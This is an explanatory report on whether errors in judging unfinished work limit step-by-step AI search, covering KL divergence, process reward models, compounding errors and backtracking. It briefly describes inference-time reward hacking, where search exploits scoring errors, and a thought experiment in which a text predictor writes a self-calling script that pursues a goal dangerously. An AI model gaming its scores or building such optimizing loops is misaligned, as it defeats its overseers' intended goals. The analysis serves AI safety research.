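# Whether unreliable judgment of unfinished work limits how far sequential AI search can go

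## How can a step-by-step search go further than picking the best of many answers?

Inference-time search gets better results from a trained AI model without further training. A program asks the model for many candidates, scores them and keeps the best. The simplest version compares finished answers once. Other versions compare unfinished answers, have the model extend the best ones, and repeat this for many rounds. This repeated search can find results that the model would almost never produce in a single attempt.

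AI risk researchers disagree about how worrying step-by-step search is. An old concern is that optimizing hard enough for a slightly wrong goal ends in catastrophe. In this report, pessimists think that inference-time search brings this danger back even if the model inside the search is harmless on its own. Optimists doubt it, mainly because a long search relies on judgments of unfinished work, which are less reliable than judgments of finished work. Assessing that doubt requires some idea of what the search does and how to measure how far it can go.

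### One round of selection

Suppose a language model has to write a mathematical proof in 20 steps, or a program with 20 functions. It assigns a probability to every possible next step and draws one, so a finished proof is the result of 20 draws. The same problem can therefore lead to different proofs. A trained model viewed as a source of outputs that each have some probability is called a policy. The outputs with a probability above zero are the policy's support.

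Best-of-n samples n finished proofs independently and keeps the one that scores highest. The score may come from execution feedback, which means running the work or checking it mechanically, as a proof checker does with a formal proof. Otherwise it comes from a learned judge, which is a trained model such as a reward model fitted to human preferences or a language model prompted to evaluate the work. In both cases the score is an outcome judgment, meaning that it assesses a finished solution.

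The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far selection moves the output away from the policy. Let p(y) be the probability that the policy produces proof y in one attempt, and q(y) the probability that the whole procedure, including selection, returns it. The KL divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the proofs that the procedure returns, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. For example, if the procedure keeps sampling until it gets a proof in some target set, and each attempt has probability P of producing one, the divergence is −log P, which is about 13.8 nats when P is one in a million.

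For best-of-n the divergence has a short formula, provided that no two outputs tie. Give each proof a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's output that scores no better. The rank of a single draw is uniform. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the rank of the winner has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under that density, and since the average of log u is −1/n, the result is

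KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

For 16 candidates this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. It is nearly exact when the n samples from the policy almost never repeat. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. The divergence there cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes, because selection can at most ensure that the better output is always chosen. A 20-step proof can take so many forms that the formula should be close to exact for 16 samples.

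Best-of-n soon becomes impractical because the amount of optimization grows only logarithmically with the number of samples. In a 2022 post for the AI company OpenAI, Hilton and Gao estimated that 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples, and considered the method suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

Even a small amount of selection can be too much if the score is imperfect. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Among many candidates, the top scorer tends to be one whose score overstates its quality, just as the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the prize (the "winner's curse"). In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved under fairly general conditions that as n, the number of sampled answers, grows,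 the true quality of the winner either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. The worrying case is a rise followed by a fall, which would not happen if the score always tracked true quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this pattern for standard best-of-n on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, where accuracy first rose with the number of samples and then dropped.

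### Twenty rounds of selection

Sequential search selects after each step of the proof. The model proposes 16 versions of the first step, a judge scores them, and the program keeps the best. The model then proposes 16 versions of the second step, each continuing from the first step that was kept, and so on up to step 20. The model writes 320 steps in total, the same as for best-of-16, but the program selects 20 times instead of once.

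The judge now has to score a partial solution. Ideally, the score would be the partial solution's value, which is the probability that it ends in success if a stated policy continues it. One can estimate this with rollouts, by letting the policy finish it several times and counting the successes, or train a model to predict it. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, trained a scorer to predict the final reward from the opening of a chat reply or other short text, and used it to choose among candidate blocks of text. Process reward models are a related kind of learned judge, trained to score the individual steps of a solution.

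By the chain rule, the probability of a proof is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the total divergence of the search is the sum of what each step adds on average. Beirami and colleagues use this to prove that selection in rounds moves the output by at most the number of rounds times the best-of-n amount. The bound holds whatever the source or quality of the scores. For 20 rounds with 16 candidates, it is 20 × 1.835, or about 36.7 nats. A single round would need about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ finished proofs to move the output that far.

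| Candidates per step | Steps written | Best-of-n on whole proofs (nats) | 20 rounds (nats, at most) | Whole proofs needed to match in one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.19 | 3.9 | about 130 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.64 | 12.7 | about 910,000 |
| 16 | 320 | 1.84 | 36.7 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 64 | 1,280 | 3.17 | 63.5 | about 10²⁸ |

An example shows how step-by-step selection affects the chance of success, which nats don't measure. Suppose each of the proof's 20 steps has a 1/5 chance of being right, regardless of the earlier steps, and one wrong step ruins the proof. A single attempt then succeeds about once in 95 trillion tries, and best-of-16 about once in 6 trillion. Now suppose a judge that always recognizes a right step chooses among 16 candidates at each step. At least one of the 16 is right with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97.2 percent, so all 20 steps are right with probability 0.972²⁰,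 or 56 percent. Best-of-n would need about 80 trillion whole proofs to match that. The divergence in this example is about 28.8 nats, below the ceiling of 36.7, because a judge that only separates right from wrong leaves many ties. If the judge picks at random, the chance of success is again one in 95 trillion.

Measured advantages are far more modest. In experiments with a small Google language model, Mudgal and colleagues matched the reward of best-of-n with up to 10 times fewer candidates. They focused on divergences below 10 nats because, they said, policies beyond that point show clear signs of overfitting to the score. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) allows larger divergences. With blocks of 16 tokens (words or word fragments), increasing the number of candidates per block from 2 to 16 raised the upper bound on the divergence from 2.9 to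 27.7 nats and the paper's measure of worst-case reward from 0.68 to 1.27. The true divergence may be much smaller than these bounds, but they show that the 20-step arithmetic describes a range in which ordinary experiments already operate.

The simplest sequential search keeps one partial solution per round. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring partial solutions at every step. Monte Carlo tree search uses repeated rollouts to estimate how good each branch is and spends more effort on the better ones. Many searches can also backtrack, undoing earlier steps and trying again from there. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, point out that any tree search can be built from two operations: giving up on an attempt that is not making progress, and returning to an earlier state with a high chance of success. Both require estimating how unfinished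 work will turn out.

### What it means to leave the support

Taken literally, none of these searches can leave the policy's support. The policy itself proposed every step that survived, so every step had a positive probability, and the product of 20 positive numbers is positive. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, note, the final layer of a standard language model gives every finite text that the generation rules permit some probability above zero. (Some settings do cut off unlikely tokens altogether, and then a search that samples under those settings cannot reach the excluded texts either.)

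Here, going further means reaching outputs that the policy would practically never produce in one attempt. Which outputs are out of reach depends on the number of attempts. If an attempt succeeds with probability s, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1−s)ⁿ, so a success is unlikely when s is far below 1/n. A solution that doesn't appear in one attempt may only be rare. In a study of reinforcement learning rather than search, Wu and colleagues tested a small model on a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles. It solved 12 percent of them in one attempt and all of them when it had 2,048 attempts at each.

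Xiang and colleagues accordingly hold that tree search, in theory, brings no fundamental shift in capability over parallel sampling. They say it improves efficiency, and cite a nearly fourfold gain on the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. That is right in principle, but the size of the gain matters in practice. Parallel sampling can make up a factor of four with more samples, but the example above would take 80 trillion proofs, which nobody could afford to generate.

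Within a single step, choosing among 16 samples can also raise the probability of any particular candidate by a factor of at most 16. If the proof needs one idea that the policy proposes once in a million tries, 16 candidates will almost certainly not include it, so even a perfect judge could not select it. Sequential search is powerful when success requires many moderately unlikely choices in a row, but it helps much less when success depends on one extremely unlikely choice, unless the search can break that choice into smaller ones and recognize progress on them.

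### Why the distance matters for AI risk

Much of the classic worry about AI concerns systems that maximize something, and a language model answering a question does not obviously maximize anything. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes a learned policy, which generalizes from its training data and tends to stay near it, from a planner, which searches afresh for the best action and can, with enough compute, diverge from its past behaviour without limit. A step-by-step search turns a policy into such a planner. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with a story in which a text predictor with no goals answers a request for paperclips with a short script that would call the model repeatedly for ideas and for code to carry them out. If someone runs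 the script, the loop around the model does the optimizing. This is a concern because of Goodhart's law. A strong search finds the places where the score and the intended goal differ, and when the steps are actions in the world, the result may be much worse than a wrong answer to a word problem. The story is a thought experiment and gives no evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but the danger it describes does not depend on the model having goals of its own.

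### The three moves of the dispute

The pessimistic argument starts from the fact that selection compounds. Each round adds to how far the search can move from the model's original output distribution, a distance measured in nats. A long search with a few candidates per round can therefore amount to picking the best of an enormous number of answers. Beirami and colleagues describe this number as an effective n that grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The mathematics is sound, but it is still unclear how much of the possible distance a real search covers, and in which direction.

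The optimist replies that each round selects unfinished work with high scores, so the search's direction is only as reliable as those scores. If the scores are noisy, much of the selection favors scoring errors, which accumulate over the steps, and the search stalls or wanders long before it reaches a remote and dangerous optimum. The technical premise has support from people who build such systems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, lists Monte Carlo tree search among its unsuccessful attempts and describes a fine-grained value model as inherently difficult to train. However, the report draws no conclusion about AI risk. The team could not make the model improve round after round through its own search, but the report grants that such a search can help at inference time when a pre-trained value model guides it. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised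 Optimization* comes close to the optimist's position on theoretical grounds, observing that planning excels in narrow, known domains such as board games and struggles in large and uncertain ones.

The pessimist's reply is that the noise can be reduced. Where a search can run a program against tests or carry out an experiment after every round, it need not rely on a learned judge. Learned judges are also models, so they should improve as models do. In 2022, Hilton and Gao reported that their true objective began to decline at roughly 10 nats of optimization, and they hoped that better reward models would allow far more. These two claims need separate evidence, because a mechanical check does not always provide the information the search needs. For example, a proof checker can confirm that the first ten steps of a proof are valid without showing whether they lead toward the theorem.

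## Why is unfinished work harder to judge than finished work?

Half a proof is harder to judge than a finished one because the judge has to predict how it will turn out, rather than decide whether it is right. The outcome depends on how the rest is written, so the same ten steps may take one model most of the way to a proof and lead another to a dead end.

### Two definitions of value

So far, value has meant the chance of success when a stated policy continues the work. The best-case value is the chance of success when the best possible continuation follows. Whether a partial proof can be completed doesn't depend on chance, so its best-case value is 1 if a correct completion exists and 0 if none does.

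Unfinished work can be scored by its best possible outcome or by its average outcome, and both methods are older than language models. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the heuristic of classical search programs as an estimate of the lowest-cost path from a state to the goal, which is a best-case measure. Monte Carlo tree search instead averages the results of rollouts under a default policy. *ReST-MCTS* (Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2024) combines the two by using the smallest number of further steps that a given model needs to reach the correct answer. Nobody can calculate this number directly, so the paper estimates it by running the model forward.

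The definitions can rank the same two pieces of work in opposite orders. Suppose a model has two unfinished proofs of one theorem. Proof A needs ten more routine steps, and the model gets each right one time in five. Proof B needs one more step, an unusual idea that the model proposes once in 1,000 tries.

| How the proof continues | Proof A succeeds | Proof B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The model finishes it in one attempt | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
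| A search picks from 16 candidates per step with a perfect judge | 75% | 1.6% |
| The best possible continuation follows | 100% | 100% |

Proof B is about 10,000 times more promising than proof A if the model finishes on its own, but proof A is nearly 50 times more promising if a search finishes the work. Both proofs have the same best-case value.

Ordinary rollouts estimate the first row of this table. A search that relied on them would pick proof B, although it would do far better with proof A. Even exact values can therefore mislead a search if they assume the wrong continuation. In *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024) found that values estimated from a different model's rollouts guided their search less well than values estimated for the model writing the solutions. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) treats the continuation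 as a design choice and recommends scoring a step by how much it improves the chance of success of a "prover" policy separate from the base policy that produces the steps.

### Correct so far and likely to succeed

A partial solution can break no rules and still be impossible to complete. One example is the n-queens puzzle, which asks for n queens on an n×n chessboard with no two attacking each other. On a 4×4 board, a player can put the first queen in a corner and add two more without any conflict. But neither of the board's two solutions has a queen in a corner, so the puzzle became unsolvable with the first queen.

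*Improved asymptotic upper bound on the n-queens completion threshold* (Nielsen, 2026) proves that on every sufficiently large n × n board, some placements of fewer than 0.216n queens, little more than a fifth of the full set, cannot be completed even though no two queens attack each other. A finished board can be checked by looking along its rows, columns and diagonals, but deciding whether a partial placement can be completed is NP-complete, so no known algorithm handles every case in polynomial time.

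Unfinished work can also be closer to success than it looks. A program with one wrong line may need only a single edit to work. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, argue that an AI agent's actions are often neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. An agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can use the back button. An agent that wants to post a comment may first have to leave the page to log in, which looks like a step away from the goal. They therefore score each action on its "promise", the chance of success after it, and its "progress", how much it changed that chance.

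Research on learned judges often blurs this distinction. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the term "process reward model" is used both for judges of whether each step is correct and for predictors of eventual success. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a strict version of the correctness definition, in which one error makes every later stage of the solution count as wrong. This works well for detecting mistakes, but it gives the same label to a solution with one small slip and to one that is wrong throughout.

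The choice of training labels affects what a judge learns. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained one judge on 860,000 examples with labels from rollouts and another on 264,000 examples with human labels for the correctness of steps. The rollout-trained judge was slightly better at choosing among eight finished answers, with an average accuracy of 65.9 percent against 64.9, though neither judge beat a majority vote, which reached 66.2 percent. The rollout-trained judge was much worse at finding the first wrong step, scoring 40.1 against 56.5 on a measure that combines performance on flawed and sound solutions. The researchers attribute this to the rollouts, which sometimes reach a right answer from a wrong step or a wrong answer from a right step.

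Predicting whether a partial solution will succeed is more useful to a search than checking that it is correct so far. Feng and colleagues define a step as correct if the model could write at least one correct solution that begins that way, which is close to asking whether the best-case value is above zero. A step can meet this definition even if the model will almost never find such a solution, and then knowing that one exists is of little use. Guiding the search with a judge of step correctness did not improve their results, which they attribute to the judge's scores not reflecting how likely the model was to complete the solution.

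### What an accurate value costs

Errors in estimated values hurt a search, but some uncertainty about unfinished work is harmless. The value of a partial solution equals the average value after the next step, weighted by the policy's probability of taking each step. A program that could compute these values exactly would therefore raise its chance of success whenever it picked a better-than-average step, even though the final outcome remained uncertain.

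The direct way to estimate a branch's chance of success is to run rollouts from it, but a few rollouts give a poor estimate when the problem is difficult. If a branch has a 5 percent chance of success, the probability that eight rollouts all fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent, so the branch usually looks worthless. With 16 rollouts the probability is still 44 percent. Both counts are realistic. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used eight rollouts per step, which they call high-variance and relatively crude, and Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained on a dataset with 16. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues got their best results by counting a step as correct if any of its eight rollouts succeeded. Under that rule, a sound step with a 5 percent chance of success would be labeled wrong about two times out of three.

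Telling two weak branches apart takes many more. Suppose one branch has a value of 5 percent and the other 10 percent. A conventional statistical test allows a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where there is none and asks for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The number of rollouts needed for each branch is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430.

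For 16 candidates at each of 20 steps, that comes to about 138,000 completed proofs. A search can work with less certainty than a scientist would want. With eight rollouts per branch and ties broken at random, it would pick the better of these two branches about 63 percent of the time.

Rarer successes are a more serious problem. In the earlier 20-step proof, where each step has a one-in-five chance of being right, the chance of completing the proof in one attempt is about 1 in 19 trillion after a correct first step and zero after a wrong one. No practical number of rollouts could distinguish the two cases. With five steps left, the value of a correct partial proof is 1 in 3,125, and 430 rollouts would have only a 13 percent chance of including a success. With three steps left, that chance rises to 97 percent. Rollouts are thus least informative early in a long search, when the policy is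 least able to finish the work. Where they are informative, they may make further search unnecessary. At a value of 5 percent, 430 rollouts would contain about 21 successful solutions on average, and a program with a reliable final check could return one of them.

Learned judges avoid much of this computation by applying what they learned from other problems. Researchers have also found ways to use the training data more efficiently. Xi and colleagues train their judge partly on its own estimates at neighbouring steps, so they don't have to run every branch to the end many times. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge to pick out one part of an agent's work that may have been decisive and then, for that part alone, compares the success rates of continuations started before and after it.

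Another approach is to have the judge report how reliable its score is. Li and colleagues noticed that standard training treats, say, 3 successes in 16 rollouts as if the true value were exactly 3/16. Their judge predicts a distribution of possible values, which is narrow when the evidence is strong and wide when it is weak. On visual mathematics problems, this improved the selection of the best of 16 answers by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points on average, depending on the underlying model. It also let a program stop early when one answer was clearly ahead, which cut token use by up to a third. The judge still has to score each step without access to later steps, and Li and colleagues note that an opening with no obvious error may still lead to a wrong answer.

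### Judging with and without hindsight

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters that a judge of unfinished work can't see what happens next. They studied six decision models, which answer a question with a choice or a probability instead of free text. JEV, Decider v1.2 and GPT Decisions were products made for this purpose, and the other three were general language models set up to answer in the same form. The main test was ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent types commands to complete tasks such as putting a heated mug on a table.

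All six models were poor at choosing actions when the order of the work mattered. JEV completed 70.8 percent of tasks that involved placing two objects in any order, but only 14.7 percent of tasks in which it had to clean, heat or cool an object before placing it. A typical failure was to put down an unheated mug because the table was nearby. Across 116 situations of this kind, JEV gave 14.6 percent of its probability to actions that led toward the required first step, such as heating. When the researchers removed the placement from the goal, the figure rose to 77.6 percent. The model could identify the required step, but it favored an easier part of the task when the goal included one.

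The researchers then had the same models judge actions in recorded attempts, showing them either only the history up to the action or the whole attempt. They also compared two questions. The "Value" question asked for the probability that the same agent, continuing after this action, would complete the task within the remaining steps, which is nearly the definition of value used here. The "Progress" question asked whether the action made a useful contribution to the goal, and its instructions included the sentence "Later success does not make an unnecessary detour useful."

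One attempt shows what hindsight changes. The task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet. The agent put the cold mug in the cabinet, took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back. JEV gave these answers to the Progress question:

| Action | Past only | Past and immediate result | Whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look around a second time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Put the unheated mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
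| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

With only the past available, JEV rated the premature placement at 0.79 and opening the microwave at 0.20, so a search that kept the highest-scoring action would have chosen the placement. Adding the immediate result made the judgment worse, because the mug was now in the cabinet and the task looked closer to completion. With the whole attempt available, opening the microwave scored 0.76 and the placement 0.60. The placement's score was still too high, since the agent had to undo it, and it was above the score for going to the microwave. The pointless second look scored low throughout, because it was clear from the history alone that it would reveal nothing new.

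Not knowing the later steps is only part of the explanation. The goal required heating the mug, so a better judge could have marked down the early placement without hindsight. The example shows a weakness in this judge but doesn't show that every judge of unfinished work must share it.

The same pattern appeared beyond the mug example. The researchers took the successful attempts that began from their 116 difficult situations and scored the first action of each. JEV's average score rose from 0.41 when it was given only the past to 0.59 when it was given the whole attempt, and the other five models' scores also rose. But hindsight helped separate useful actions from useless ones only for some questions. Across 462 attempts, actions that achieved a subgoal averaged 0.66 on the Progress question, while actions that changed nothing averaged 0.30. On the Value question, the averages were 0.63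 and 0.58. The Value question asks whether the task will succeed, and once the whole attempt is visible, the answer is the same at every step.

Liu and colleagues next used JEV's scores to train a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The baseline used only outcome rewards, which depend on how each attempt ends, while the other versions added JEV's score for each action. The second test, WebShop, is a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description.

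| Training signal | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards alone | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Plus Value scores, past only | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Plus Progress scores, past only | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Plus Value scores, whole attempt | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Plus Progress scores, whole attempt | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Progress scores assigned with hindsight worked best, which supports the view that unfinished work is harder to judge. But scores based only on the past still beat outcome rewards alone, by about 6 points on ALFWorld and 10 on WebShop, so judgments of unfinished work were useful despite being noisy. They were less useful where the order of steps mattered. Compared with outcome rewards alone, past-only Value scores raised success on tasks with two independent placements from 53.5 to 73.6 percent, but slightly lowered it on cleaning and heating tasks.

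These results apply only in part to search. Training averages over thousands of scores, so some of the errors cancel out, whereas a search acts on each score as it comes. Liu and colleagues consider their judges better suited to scoring completed attempts than to filtering actions before the rest of the attempt exists. They took the baseline figures from an earlier study, and they tested each trained model with three random seeds, which does not show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. Both environments consist of text, and no attempt was longer than 30 actions. Software projects and scientific research involve much longer chains of dependent steps, and the researchers list such tasks as an open question.

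### Where the difference disappears

Some unfinished work is easy to judge. In route planning, the straight-line distance to the destination never exceeds the distance by road. Wei and colleagues note that the classical search algorithm A* is guaranteed to find the shortest route if it never overestimates the remaining distance. The estimate doesn't need to be accurate, and it requires no rollouts.

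The n-queens puzzle has easy positions too. *The n-queens completion problem* (2021) proves that on large boards any conflict-free placement of at most n/60 queens can be completed, so a search can't go irreversibly wrong that early. Some dead ends are also easy to prove. Nielsen assigns a weight to every row, column and diagonal so that the lines through each free square have a combined weight of at least 1. Each missing queen must go on a free square, and no two queens can share a line, so the lines the missing queens occupy must have a total weight at least equal to the number of those queens. If all the lines together weigh less than that, the position can't be completed. A computer can find the best weights efficiently, but a position that passes this test may still be impossible to complete. The general problem is hard because of the positions that neither result settles.

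Finished work can also be hard to judge. A reader can miss a gap in a long proof written in ordinary language, or overlook bad reasoning because the answer is right. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested judges on mathematical solutions that contained an error but reached the correct answer. On average, their own two models located the error in 54 and 58 percent of cases, and every other openly available judge located it in fewer than half.

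Software offers a direct counterexample to the claim that unfinished work is harder to judge than finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models from late 2025 to predict whether coding agents would succeed at 100 difficult programming tasks. The models made predictions before the agent started, at three points during its work, and after it finished. They could read the code but not run it or see the test results. The researchers measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

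| Model | Before the work | During the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.52 to 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.49 to 0.64 | 0.51 |

All three models were slightly worse at judging finished work than work that had not begun. The differences were too small to be statistically significant with 100 tasks, but there was no sign that finished work was easier to judge, as expected. An ideal judge could not do worse after seeing the finished code, because it could ignore the code. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracted the models from the difficulty of the task. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted an average success rate of 73 percent when reviewing finished code, while the true rate was 35 percent. Asking the models to look for bugs made them less overconfident. It also seemed to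 help Claude and Gemini tell good work from bad, although these gains were not statistically significant either.

The optimist's premise therefore depends on how good the final check is. A proof checker or a reliable set of tests can establish whether finished work is correct while leaving it uncertain whether unfinished work will succeed, so finished work can be much easier to judge. Without such a check, a model may be close to guessing in both cases. The contrast the optimist relies on then disappears, but this doesn't help the search, which would have little reliable guidance at any stage.

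## How do errors in judging single steps add up over a long search?

Even a judge that is usually right makes many mistakes over a long search. How much harm they do depends mainly on whether the search can recover from them. Some only slow the search down, while others remove the last route to a solution.

### Slow progress and no progress

A toy model illustrates the difference between slowing a search and stopping it. In each round, the search draws 16 versions of the next step and keeps the one with the highest score. True quality and scores both follow a bell curve, and their correlation is r, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. The highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the true quality of the chosen step averages r × 1.77 standard deviations above the mean.

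If the average step neither helps nor harms the work, the search makes progress with any positive r. With constant noise and r = 0.1, it gains about 0.18 standard deviations per round and needs ten times as many rounds as it would with a perfect judge.

But many ways of continuing difficult work make it worse. Suppose the average step lowers quality by 0.8 standard deviations. With r = 0.5, selection adds 0.88, so the work improves by about 0.08 per round. With r = 0.37, selection adds only 0.65, and the work loses about 0.15 per round however long the search runs. The break-even point is r = 0.45. Just above it, the outcome of a search depends heavily on luck. With r = 0.5, the average gain after 50 rounds is about 4 standard deviations, but roughly a quarter of searches would leave the work worse than it was at the start.

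Scoring more candidates can compensate for a weak judge. With 100 candidates, the highest score is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which turns the loss at r = 0.37 into a gain of 0.13 per round. This assumes that r is the same for extreme scores as for ordinary ones, and that it stays constant as the work develops. The second assumption may fail. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that a judge's accuracy probably depends on how far the partial solution is from its training data. If r drops below the break-even point partway through, the search improves the work for a while and then makes it worse.

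### Permanent mistakes

In the toy model, a good round can make up for a bad one, but a search that discards partial solutions may not be able to recover from a mistake. Suppose only one path leads to a solution, and the search has a fixed probability of keeping it at each step. The probability that the path survives the whole search is the per-step probability raised to the power of the number of steps.

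| Steps | 95% kept per step | 99% kept per step | 99.9% kept per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 13% | 82% |

For an even chance of success, the error rate per step can be at most about 1.4 percent in a 50-step search and 0.07 percent in a 1,000-step search. The judge's error rate therefore has to fall in proportion as the search gets longer.

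If a reliable check exists at the end, the program can start again after a failure. At 95 percent accuracy per step, it would need an average of about 3 runs for 20 steps and 13 for 50, which is practical, but about 28,500 for 200. In many tasks, a single error also matters less than it does here, because there are several good paths and losing one leaves the others. Compounding errors are a serious problem for long tasks with few solutions if the search can't return to paths it discarded.

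### What guidance at each step saves

Researchers in several areas of machine learning use the term "curse of horizon" for the way long sequences of decisions tend to amplify small errors. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) worked out when this happens to a language model guided by an imperfect judge, and when an algorithm can prevent it.

In the simplest version of the setting, the aim is to match the target distribution, which is the policy's distribution over answers with the failures removed. A program that knows the exact value of every partial solution can do this by building the answer one step at a time. It picks each step with probability proportional to the policy's probability of that step multiplied by the value of the resulting partial solution.

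The saving in computation depends on coverage. Sequence-level coverage is the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any complete answer, and step-level coverage is the same measure for a single step, given the steps before it. In the earlier 20-step proof, where each step had a one-in-five chance of being right, sequence-level coverage is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, and step-level coverage is 5. The computation needed to sample whole answers until one succeeds grows with sequence-level coverage, while the computation needed to build the answer step by step with exact values grows with step-level coverage times the number of steps, which here is 5 × 20 = 100.

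Botta and colleagues give an even simpler case, in which a model that produces random bits has to write a string of D zeros. On average, this takes 2ᴰ × D calls to the model without a judge of partial strings, and 2D calls with a perfect one. For a string of 20 zeros, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

Botta and colleagues prove that writing an acceptable string can be NP-hard even when checking a finished one is easy. A perfect judge of partial strings would make writing one easy, so in those cases its judgments must themselves be hard to compute, and real searches have to approximate them.

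### How a small bias grows

Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate the effect of an approximate judge with a model that writes random strings of the letters a, b and c. A string succeeds if it contains no c. The judge correctly rejects any string containing a c, but it overrates any partial string that ends in a by a small fraction ε. If ε is 10 percent, a program using this judge picks a 52.4 percent of the time and b the rest, when it should pick each equally often.

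This bias is hard to notice over 20 letters, where the average string contains 10.5 a's instead of 10. Over 400 letters, the average string contains about 210 instead of 200, a shift about as large as the standard deviation of 10. Over 10,000 letters, the shift is 238 and the standard deviation is only 50, so the program's typical output hardly overlaps with the target. The shift grows in proportion to the number of steps H, while the standard deviation grows with √H, so the distortion is of order ε√H until it reaches its maximum.

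Every string in this example still succeeds, but the error changes the mix of strings the program produces. This would matter only to someone who cared about the mix. The example is evidence that small errors can add up, but not that they make a search fail.

The search does worse in their other example. The model writes random zeros and ones, and the aim is to favor strings with more ones, so that ones make up about 73 percent of the digits. The judge correctly scores each string as it stood before its latest digit, and this late score is never wrong by more than a factor of two. But a zero and a one always get the same score, so the program writes 50 percent ones, just as the unguided model would.

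A judge may score a step accurately only after the next step has been taken. For example, a judge of household tasks that Liu and colleagues tested gave a low score to opening the microwave until it had the agent's next action as input. A late score still shows whether the previous step was good, but a program that only moves forward can't use it.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors stay bounded as the search gets longer if the scores are consistent, meaning that they are the exact values for some slightly different goal. There is no particular reason to expect this of scores from a judge trained separately on many partial solutions.

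A search can also go wrong with exact values if it always keeps the highest-scoring options. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a task that shows this. With strings of 20 random bits, any string that begins with 1 earns a reward of about 0.002. A string that begins with 0 earns 1 if its last ten bits are all 0 and nothing otherwise, so these strings average about 0.001. A search that keeps the higher value at each step chooses 1 first and ends up with 0.002. A beam of 16 doesn't help, because after five bits the 16 partial strings that begin with 1 fill it. A search that picks each bit with probability proportional to its value starts with 0 a third of the time and then earns the full reward.

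### Why random backtracking helps

Backtracking is an obvious remedy for a late or mistaken score. Botta and colleagues tried a simple version that erases the last few tokens when a trained judge rejects the text, then continues with the model's most likely tokens. This improved both accuracy and efficiency, but someone has to decide how much to erase and how often.

VGB, an algorithm by Rohatgi and colleagues, uses the scores to make these decisions. It treats the search as a random walk on a tree in which each branch is a possible next step. At each move, it stays where it is half the time, which helps the walk converge. Otherwise, it goes forward to a continuation or back to the partial solution one step shorter, choosing among these options in proportion to their weights. The weight of each continuation is the policy's probability of that step multiplied by the judge's score for the result.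 The weight of going back is the judge's score for the current partial solution. After a fixed number of moves, VGB returns its current position if that is a finished answer, and otherwise starts again.

Suppose the current partial solution has a score of 0.2, and two next steps are equally likely, with scores of 0.3 and 0.1. The weights are 0.15 and 0.05 for the two steps forward and 0.2 for going back, so when VGB moves, it goes back half the time. If the judge overrates the current partial solution and gives it 0.4, that chance rises to two thirds.

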